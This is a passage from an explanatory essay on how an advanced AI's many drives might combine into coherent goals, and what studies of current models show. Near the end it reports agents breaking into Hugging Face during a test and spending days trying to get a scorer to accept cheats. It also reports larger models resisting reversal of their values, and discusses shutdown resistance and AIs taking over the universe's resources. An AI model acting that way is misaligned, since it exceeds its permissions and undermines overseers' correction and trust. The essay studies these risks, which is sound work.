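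No programmer could answer all such questions beforehand, so Petersen concludes that an AI with complicated goals has to learn what its goals are. Learning requires a standard of correctness, but if the AI corrects its goal to serve a deeper one, the deeper one was its final goal all along. Petersen therefore proposes coherence as the standard. The AI compares its possible goals, its plans and its beliefs about the world, and revises any of them as needed to resolve conflicts. For example, if its goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, it looks for other considerations to decide between the two.

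Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. His main example is Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to plot against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no clear boundary between a future self and a descendant, so an AI would cooperate with its successors too.

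Petersen's next step is more doubtful. He argues that the AI would see its designers as earlier parts of the same chain and treat their goals as relevant to its own. Because those goals connect with other people's, the AI would end up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which he thinks is close to ethical reasoning. But an AI has reason to shape its successors because they can still bring about what it wants, and that reason doesn't apply to its predecessors. People know that natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but few adopt fitness as a goal. The argument is stronger for an AI that regards its own drives as rough attempts to capture something, since its designers' intentions would then be evidence of what the drives were meant to capture.

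Petersen himself gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He accepts that the argument fails for a simple goal that someone could specify exactly, such as copying one precisely described paperclip.

### Drives as a committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested that we should expect a system made of several agents to have gaps in its preferences. For example, a two-person committee might own a pizza and change it only by unanimous agreement. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Nobody can exploit the committee, and it has no hidden preference between the two pizzas.

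Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any set of preferences that isn't circular. He gave financial markets as an example. They are hard to exploit, yet in general no utility function describes them, because their behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. He thought people, too, were probably more like committees than single maximizers.

Wentworth changed his mind four years later, after Soares persuaded him that the members of such a committee would make deals. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) is based partly on their conversation. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using the example of John and David, who share a pizza and sometimes have the chance to swap it for another. Either of them can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes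 any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes miss the chance to move from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps.

Both can do better by signing a contract beforehand. John agrees to give up his veto with one probability, and David with another. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The scores in this table come from Wentworth and Lorell, and the chances are invented for illustration.

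| Topping | John's score | David's score | Chance without contract | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 40% | 40% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 30% | 40% |

John's average score rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and David's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. Once no such deals remain, a utility function describes the committee's preferences. On this view, an AI's conflicting drives themselves give it a reason to turn itself into an expected utility maximizer.

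Wentworth and Lorell call the argument a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, it has the members ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract, and it assumes they agree about which swaps are likely to come up. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley added that the argument considers only one rule for deciding with incomplete preferences. Under that rule, the agent looks only at the current swap and turns it down if any member objects. He agrees that this leads to losses, but his own rule doesn't, so an agent that follows his rule has less need of a contract.

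Thornley also has a practical reason for wanting gaps to last. He has proposed training AIs to have no preference between outcomes in which people shut them down at different times, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. He was still developing this idea in 2025. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the proposal could fail if the AIs would choose to fill their gaps.

It is also unclear what a deal between drives would involve. A simple drive, such as a tendency to approach any diamond nearby, can't negotiate. One critic of shard theory complained that it begins with simple reflexes like this and ends with competing drives that behave like rational agents, without explaining how the reflexes become such drives. Perhaps the AI would bargain on its drives' behalf by looking for an arrangement that satisfies all of them better than the present one. Keeping such an agreement would be easier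 for the AI than for people, because it could build the terms into its successor.

Ngo has turned the committee picture into a research programme he calls coalitional agency, which treats an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have reasons to cooperate honestly with one another. He announced it in his 2024 posts about squiggles, in response to the objection to his own argument that he found most compelling, and developed it in 2025. One way to organise a coalition is to add up its members' goals into a single score, but Ngo considers this inflexible.

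Suppose an AI has a spare machine that can make either clocks or crystals but can't switch between them later. A coalition of drives, some favoring clocks and others crystals, might prefer tossing a coin to giving the machine to either side, because the coin gives both a fair chance. An expected utility maximizer can't have that preference, because the toss's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes and so can't exceed the higher one. A coalition that cares about fairness in this way therefore violates the Independence condition. It also needs a way to stick to the result, because the losing side would gain from a second toss.

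### Four possible results

The most familiar result is a weighted sum, a single score in which each drive has a fixed weight. This is most likely if the AI reviews all its drives together, if the drives compete for the same resources, and if waste would hurt the AI, for example because it has rivals. Even a minor drive then counts, though it may get very few resources.

A single drive might come to dominate instead. Drives that are active while the AI redesigns itself have an advantage. If the AI revises itself by writing code, a drive towards elegant code might have far more influence on the result than a drive towards friendly conversation. Training can also strengthen one drive over the others. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner considers a drive towards power that keeps growing because seeking power keeps being useful, and notes that the AI's other drives would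 give it a reason to prevent this. A quick revision, made before the AI understands what it would lose, would favour the dominant drive, while a slower one would give the AI time to protect the others.

Alternatively, the drives could form a lasting coalition with agreed shares. Suppose drives towards clocks and crystals have bargaining positions of 70 and 30. The AI could choose the share x of its resources for clocks that maximizes

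x<sup>0.7</sup> · (1 − x)<sup>0.3</sup>

The best split gives clocks 70 per cent of the resources and crystals 30 per cent. An AI can follow this rule and still have a utility function, because the formula gives each possible split a score. A coalition is more likely if each drive can block a revision that ignores it and if the AI can make binding commitments. It is also more likely if the first resources given to each goal matter much more than later ones, because every drive then gains more from a secure share than from a gamble on getting everything.

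Finally, each drive could keep control of the AI's behavior in different situations, as in Kokotajlo's if-else compromise. Defenders of this possibility point out that an AI can be extremely good at pursuing a goal during a task without having any goal that it pursues everywhere. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't form a single utility function. This outcome is most likely for AIs that do short, separate tasks and keep little memory between them.

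Long projects make it harder to keep drives apart. Someone who ignored free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change the habit. Similarly, an AI that works for months on a research problem will find that drives from other situations interrupt its work, and its research goal gives it a reason to suppress them. But the AI could solve this by limiting when each drive applies, without combining them all into a plan for the universe.

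### The diamond dispute

Turner and Soares disagreed in 2022 about how an AI's drive to make diamonds would fare when the AI revises itself. Turner's post told a story in which fairly simple training methods produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they avoid the complexity of human values while still testing whether developers can give an AI the goal they intend. The training counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone or makes fewer diamonds than it could, as long as it makes a great many and doesn't pursue some odd proxy unrelated to diamonds.

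In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Soares objected that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. He argued that to make the AI capable of thought, developers would have to reward it for other things, which would create many other drives. He also complained that the real problem is to build an AI that maximizes diamonds, which is much harder than building one that makes a little diamond.

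Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve the harder problem, and gave a simple argument for the easier one. An AI that chooses mainly by which option leads to more diamonds will reject a stable utility function that produces none, because adopting it would lead to fewer diamonds. He therefore expects that if the drive towards diamonds is strong when the AI combines its drives into a common utility function, the AI will probably make lots of them.

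Turner's argument is sound if the AI decides mainly by diamonds, but Soares disputes that assumption. An AI with 200 drives may not decide that way, especially while it is redesigning itself. The diamond drive could still get a share of the resources as part of a coalition of drives, and even a small share of a galaxy's matter would make an enormous quantity of diamond. That would be enough for Turner's purposes, though Soares would count it as a failure. Like Turner, people who hope an AI would keep some concern for humans need only a small share.

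Even a strong drive might come to aim at something else. As the AI learns more, it may come to think about matter in terms that have no exact equivalent of "diamond". Turner expects a smart enough AI to protect the concept, because its current plans depend on it. One reader of his post was less sure, and suggested that this wish could be all that keeps the AI from moving to ever more alien concepts. The concept could also drift before the AI is smart enough to protect it.

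### Two routes to complicated final goals

None of the four results determines how many final goals an AI ends up with or how complicated they are. A weighted sum, for example, could have three terms or three thousand. Yudkowsky's comments on Ngo's post describe two ways a superintelligence could end up with goals far more complicated than human ones.

The first, mentioned in the previous section, is that training creates preferences very quickly and a significant fraction of them survive reflection. If training left an AI with 10,000 preferences and only 2 per cent survived, it would still have 200. How many survive depends on how the AI resolves conflicts between them. An AI that does so by setting rates of exchange between its goals, or by giving each a share of resources, keeps them all, while one that looks for a deeper principle might keep only a few. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts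 keep all the goals, since they determine how options are ranked without removing anything that a member of the committee cares about.

The second route is that strange, detailed noise in the first version of the AI's process of reflection becomes permanent. Suppose the AI weights each goal by how often it came up in its recent records, which happen to include a lot of work on greenhouses. Later, more careful versions could recognise that the weights came from an accident, but they would have the same reason to keep them that Häggström's paperclip maximizer has to keep its goal. Studying an AI's drives beforehand could help predict goals that came by the first route, but it would help much less with the second, because the noise might come from whatever the AI happened to be doing when it first examined itself.

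## How coherent the goals of present models are

Present language models have not rewritten their own goals in any of these ways, but researchers can measure how consistently they behave after training. The results seem to conflict. One team found that models' mistakes become more erratic the longer they work on a problem, while another found that larger models' preferences fit a single score better. Much of the conflict arises because people use "incoherent" to mean several different things.

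### What erratic behaviour can mean

Suppose an AI runs a workshop and makes clocks on Monday and crystals on Tuesday. It might have more than one goal, valuing both clocks and crystals, and have switched because crystals were cheaper to make on Tuesday. Its preferences might instead be inconsistent, so that it makes clocks when told to "produce" and crystals when told to "manufacture". Or it might have wanted clocks on both days and made a random error on Tuesday, such as misreading a number.

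Nobody could tell these cases apart from two days of output, but a longer series of tests could.

| | Repeat the same question | Reword the question | Change the amounts on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many goals, consistently weighed | Same answer | Same answer | The AI switches at a steady rate of exchange |
| Inconsistent preferences | Often the same answer | The answer changes | The rate differs between tests, or the choices go round in a circle |
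| Random errors | Answers scatter | Answers scatter about as much as before | A steady rate appears after averaging |

Averaging many answers removes random errors, but not a wording effect that recurs every time. The tests also need options that differ clearly in value to the agent, because even a consistent agent will give scattered answers when it hardly cares which option it gets. A real system can make random errors, be swayed by wording and be nearly indifferent between some options, all at once.

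### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He wrote that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly sabotage themselves. When a language model does something unexpected, it is almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of its instructions. Its behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and on chance.

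Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking scientists he knew to list 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, all without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, the smarter the first group ranked an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it. He calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence.

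The disagreement may come from the question they answered, which covered both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A sea anemone does so few things that one simple goal accounts for most of them, whereas a person has dozens of projects that may not conflict. So the rankings may partly reflect that smarter creatures want more things, as the commenter who compared the dog with the paramecium argued. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because we understand fewer of their actions.

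### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgements with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance.

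Suppose, for example, that a model answers a four-option question 30 times and the right answer is A. One version of the measure uses the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C ten times each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A 27 times, B three times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

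The main results use a different formula based on probabilities, but the team found the same pattern with each version they tried. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones exist now. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about matters such as the models' own survival. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

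The clearest result is that a larger share of the error came from variance on questions that took more reasoning and software problems that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. In the most extreme cases, what a model said about itself varied between attempts. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

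However, long reasoning may not be the cause. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Any model's answers to those questions would vary more when it reasoned at length.

Model size had a mixed effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The length of the reasoning predicted error-incoherence much better than size did. The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

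Averaging several of o4-mini's attempts at the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo one attempt before making another. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and will not serve any stable goal. They say such failures may resemble industrial accidents, as when an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the plant melts down. They see no reason for a language model to act as an optimizer unless training makes it one, but they still worry about bad goals that training rewards. They say bias can come from a failure of inner or outer alignment.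 Better training would reduce every source of error except outer misalignment, where the objective itself is wrong, so they want more research on reward hacking.

### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online soon after the paper, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that in most of the experiments on size, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew, and that the small networks in the optimizer experiment had high bias because they were weak, not because they had a different goal.

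The last row of the Brier example points to a more serious problem for studying goals. The model there gives the same wrong answer three times in 30, yet 90 per cent of its error counts as variance. A model that sabotaged one project in ten, always for the same purpose, would get the same score. The measure shows whether a model fails in the same way on every attempt at a task, but an AI with a stable hidden goal might act on it only occasionally.

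The tasks are also a poor test of goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception about chemistry. Bias on GPQA and MMLU therefore mostly measures ignorance, which unsurprisingly shrinks as models grow. The questions about survival are more relevant, but they measure what models say they would do rather than what they do.

Replying below the critique, the paper's team accepted some of these points. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

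Another commenter there proposed distinguishing relative coherence (how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements) from absolute coherence (the ability to bring many parts together for one task). A nematode worm might have more relative coherence than a person, and a person more than the first machine that is substantially smarter than people. Yet a civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the worm than next to either of the others. A powerful AI could likewise be messy and still have enough absolute coherence to take most of what others need, which is a good reason not to treat the hot mess findings as reassurance, even if they turn out to hold for much stronger systems.

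### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that models are becoming more consistent comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

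They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce these probabilities. In their method, which is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the scores into a probability. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of scores predicts the choices well, the preferences don't fit a utility function.

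The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Coin tosses would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models' scores for gambles were closer to the average score of the possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the scores from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

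Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny favouring any country if asked directly. A good fit to the forced choices does not reveal this inconsistency between the model's choices and its direct answers.

The study is evidence about how consistent the models' preferences are, particularly whether they make the circular choices that the money pump exploits. It does not suggest that the models have few goals, since one utility function can cover hundreds of separate concerns.

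The method also makes models look somewhat more consistent than they are. A model that always answered "A" regardless of the options would appear indifferent between every pair once the researchers combined the two orders. Similarly, the random variation in the Thurstone model absorbs any effect that differs from one question to the next, leaving a ranking of averages.

### Preferences that change with the wording

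Studies that vary the format of the question find much less stability. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models on cultural values by asking about the values directly and by having models choose between versions of a cover letter. When it changed superficial features of the survey, such as whether the answer scale ran upwards or downwards, every model's answers shifted significantly, and the overall change was often larger than one standard deviation among human respondents. A cultural difference found with one format could therefore disappear with another.

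Some researchers also test models for the framing effects that psychologists have found in people. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles a model states with the choices it makes in concrete cases, and rewords the cases to see whether the choices change. In one case, the model chooses between a treatment programme with a certain result and one with a gamble, and the researchers vary how they describe the number of people saved.

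*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test for a single score. It looks at systems that use a language model to convert someone's description of their tastes into numbers. One type of question asks what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the answers came from a single dollar scale, they would have to add up. For example, if the second offer is worth $20 more than the first, and the third $10 more than the second, the third must be worth $30 more than the first. The paper reports that the models' judgements failed its tests, though these were guesses about a user's preferences, not the models' own.

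These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank hundreds of outcomes with almost no circular preferences in one format and rank them somewhat differently in another. This is the case in the second row of the table at the start of this section, where preferences are stable within each situation but inconsistent across situations. It also fits the idea that a prompt selects among personas, since emergent misalignment shows how much a change of character can change a model's answers.

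Economists have methods for separating preferences from mistakes, and researchers have begun to apply them to models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) uses fifteen kinds of choice task, ten established in economics and five new. It estimates one utility function, covering social and environmental preferences, from all the tasks together, because no single task could determine every part of it. It then checks whether the result matches the preferences the same models show in strategic interactions. This design is better than using a single type of forced choice because it should filter out preferences that appear in only one format.

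### Do models work for what they prefer?

A final goal affects what an agent does as well as how it answers questions about outcomes. A paperclip maximizer would write a better essay if doing so earned it more paperclips. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether anything like this happens in seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

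The researchers first repeated the forced-choice method on religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94 per cent, so the models' preferences again looked consistent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing which outcome a win would fund.

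Across 8,400 pairs, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to do better, because adding a plea to try hard made their entries win 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" made them win 61.2 per cent. When the prize was something harmful that developers had probably trained models to avoid, the entries beat those with no stated prize only 40.5 per cent of the time.

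So the models could adjust their effort, and descriptions of the stakes could influence it, but their own rankings did not. The simplest explanation is that a ranking from forced choices reflects consistent opinions about outcomes that do little to direct the model's work. People are often like this too, and may sincerely prefer one charity to another without writing a better report when their favourite benefits. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, though that makes the effect of harmful stakes harder to explain. However, Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences did predict the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

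Beliefs about the grader, by contrast, had a large effect on o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. A model's work may depend little on the model's opinions about countries and policies and a great deal on its beliefs about how someone will score the work.

### Measuring goals in agents

The most common way to measure goal-directedness is to pick a goal, work out the best way to pursue it, and compare the agent's actions with that. But an agent that fails may still be pursuing the goal as well as it can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins with ordinary tests of ability, then changes the environment in controlled ways and gives the agent tasks with several goals, including goals that the task only implies. Finally, it searches the model's internal activity for information about the goal, an approach similar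 to the work on the maze network.

Internal evidence matters here because the same behaviour usually fits several goals, as it did in CoinRun. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses the sceptical view that a goal may be partly a feature of the observer's description. Tests in which the researcher supplies the goal are also limited, because they measure how well an agent pursues what someone has asked for, and an agent could do that perfectly without any lasting goals of its own.

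Incidents outside planned experiments give some evidence about what agents pursue without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents did so because they wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

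In that example, many agents pursued one narrow aim for a long time, which is hard to describe as a hot mess. However, the aim came from the test, and there is no sign that the agents would have kept pursuing it after the test ended.

### How far the evidence reaches

Preferences in a fixed format become more consistent as models get larger, but errors on the hardest questions do not. All of these systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, so extending either trend that far would be a guess. The hot mess results also come from 2025 models, and companies have since worked hard to make agents reliable on longer tasks.

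The conditions of the experiments matter more than the size of the models. The arguments in the previous section predict that an AI will become consistent because inconsistency makes it lose something it wants. A model that gives contradictory answers to a survey loses nothing. It usually doesn't know about the contradiction, because it gets each question in a separate conversation and its weights stay the same. None of the models in these studies could review its past choices, notice the conflicts and change itself or a successor to remove them. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to become more coherent. He suggests watching for when intelligence and coherence begin to rise together.

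The averaging experiment gives a hint of how self-correction might work. Combining o4-mini's attempts removed variance but left the bias untouched. An AI that checked its important decisions by running many copies of itself would likewise remove its random errors but keep whatever the copies had in common, including any consistent wrong aim. We could then learn little from its scattered mistakes today about what it would pursue afterwards. An effect of wording would be harder to remove, since every copy given the same wording would share it.

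Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing a model's preferences about changes to its own values. They described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how strongly it preferred each future. Larger models were less willing to accept a reversal of their strong preferences. This agrees with Häggström's argument that an agent judges a new goal by the goal it already has. But this result also comes from forced choices, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives reason to doubt that a model would act to prevent such a change.

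## How a mix of goals can still fill the universe with a few patterns

The AI in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* has roughly 200 wants, such as symmetry and elegant code. It adds them into one score and chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Whether such an AI would fill the universe with many different things depends much less on the number of wants than on how the score from each want grows as the AI devotes more resources to it.

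The AI's wants compete because resources are limited. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone offering the AI the ability to be happy. It would refuse, because any resources it used for happiness would no longer be available for symmetry, elegant code and its other goals. Symmetry and elegant code compete with each other in the same way.

### When the score is a plain sum

The simplest case has additive goals and one scarce resource, which we can call energy. The AI's score is

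U = w<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>200</sub>y<sub>200</sub>r<sub>200</sub>

For each goal, w is the points per item, y is the number of items made per unit of energy, and r is the energy the AI gives to the goal. The product wy is therefore the points per unit of energy.

Suppose Yudkowsky's AI from the first section, which wants paperclips, staples and giant clocks, could use a unit of energy to make any of the following.

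| | Points per item (w) | Items per unit of energy (y) | Points per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2 | 505 | 1,010 |
| Clocks | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Staples | 3 | 330 | 990 |

If the AI moves a unit of energy from clocks to paperclips, it loses 1,000 points and gains 1,010. The trade is the same for every unit, so the AI keeps going until it makes only paperclips. It would give up 499 paperclips for a clock, but it never builds one because the same energy scores more as paperclips. Splitting the energy equally between the three goals would have lowered its score by only about 1 per cent. Many people would happily accept that loss to have some clocks around, but the AI would do so only if its score included a preference for a mixture.

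Adding more goals shrinks the leading goal's advantage, but that goal still gets everything. Suppose 200 goals have rates scattered at random across ten orders of magnitude. The best rate will typically beat the second best by something like 10 per cent. With 2,000 goals, the lead will typically be nearer 1 per cent.

So a complete list of an AI's wants, with the exact weight of each, would not be enough to predict what it would build. How easy each thing is to make matters at least as much, and that depends on technology nobody has invented yet. The AI could build something it wants only a little instead of what it wants most, if the first is much easier to make.

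### Several scarce resources

A real AI would run into more than one limit. Suppose it has 100 units of energy and 100 units of metal, and can make three kinds of things.

| | Points | Energy needed | Metal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Clock | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Bell | 5 | 2 | 2 |

If the AI makes only crystals, it runs out of energy after 33 of them and scores 200 points. If it makes only clocks, it runs out of metal and also scores 200. Fifty bells use up both supplies and score 250. The best plan is 25 crystals and 25 clocks, which also uses up both supplies but scores 300. So a second limit can make it worthwhile to build a second kind of thing.

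A third kind of object, the bell, is still not worth making. Two bells use four units of energy and four of metal, the same as one crystal and one clock together. The bells score 10 points and the crystal and clock score 12, so the AI can improve any plan that contains bells by replacing them with crystals and clocks.

Linear programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with problems of this form, has a general theorem: if m limits bind (meaning that the AI runs up against them), some best plan uses at most m kinds of thing. To see why, imagine a plan with three kinds of thing and two limits. The AI can always make more of some and less of others while using exactly the same energy and metal. If this changes the score, the AI should move in the direction that raises it. If it doesn't, the AI loses nothing by moving. In either case, it can continue until it has stopped making one of the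 three.

An AI with five binding limits therefore needs at most five patterns, whether it has 200 additive wants or 200,000. It is hard to say how many limits would bind for a superintelligence, but they might include energy, certain elements and the time before distant galaxies move out of reach. Nuclear reactions can use energy to turn one element into another, which might merge some of these limits. Shortages also differ from place to place, so an AI might make one thing near stars, where energy is plentiful, and another in cold clouds of gas. Each kind of place adds a few patterns, but the same kinds recur throughout the universe, and the AI would fill all places of the same kind in the same way.

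### Why the patterns might be tiny

If an AI scores one point for each thing of a certain kind, it gets the most points by making each one as small as it can be while still counting. An ordinary paperclip contains about 10<sup>22</sup> atoms. If a clip-shaped molecule of a thousand atoms also counted, the same metal would make about 10<sup>19</sup> of them. The answer to Petersen's question about whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts as a paperclip would then determine what almost all of the universe looked like.

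The result changes if larger things score more. Suppose a thing of size s uses resources in proportion to s and scores s<sup>b</sup> points. The points per unit of resource are then proportional to

s<sup>b − 1</sup>

With b = 0, every clock scores the same whatever its weight, so the smallest is best. With b = 1, the AI scores clocks by weight, so a ton of small clocks is as good as one clock weighing a ton. With b = 2, doubling a clock's weight doubles the points from each unit of metal, so the AI would build the largest clocks that physics allows. Very small clocks may be harder to assemble or more likely to break, in which case the best size would be somewhere in between.

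Yudkowsky's guess that squiggles would be small rests on a looser version of this. In his reply to Ngo, he noted that people buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars because they can spend the money they save on more fun later. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the guess, so it would apply equally to an AI that built giant clocks.

### Goals that can be satisfied

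Under every goal discussed so far, the thousandth galaxy is worth as much as the first. Many human wants are instead saturable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them completely or almost completely. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses oxygen as an example. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. People's wish for wealth, or for a better world, is much harder to satisfy. Anyone who has both kinds of want will always have a use for more resources.

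Suppose that one galaxy would completely satisfy each of 199 goals and that the 200th can never have enough. If we measure resources in galaxies, the score is

U = w<sub>1</sub> min(r<sub>1</sub>, 1) + … + w<sub>199</sub> min(r<sub>199</sub>, 1) + c · r<sub>200</sub>

Because of the min(r, 1) term, each of the first 199 goals stops adding points once it has one galaxy, while the last goal adds c points for every galaxy, without limit. If the AI can reach a billion galaxies, it will give at most 199 of them (about 0.00002 per cent) to the first 199 goals and at least 999,999,801 to the last. Any of the first 199 goals whose galaxy would score fewer than c points gets nothing.

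Few real goals would stop so abruptly. We can instead imagine that each extra galaxy removes about 63 per cent of whatever dissatisfaction remains, so that the goal scores W(1 − e<sup>−r</sup>). The AI will stop adding to it when another galaxy would do more for the unsaturable goal, which happens at

r = ln(W / c)

Even if this goal at first gave the AI a million times as many points as the unsaturable goal for the same resources, it would get only about 14 galaxies, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. If all 199 goals were like this, together they would get about 2,750 of the billion galaxies.

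Goals that sound modest may need more than this. The supplement's example is an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. Once the car is red, the AI could still spend energy checking the colour and building defences in case anybody tried to paint it blue. If the chance of failure falls only in inverse proportion to the resources spent, the formula gives √(W / c) instead of the logarithm, or 1,000 galaxies for the same million-to-one ratio. If the AI had no other goal, it would spend everything on the car. The universe would then contain the red car and an enormous number of identical guards and sensors, which the AI wanted only as a means of keeping the car red.

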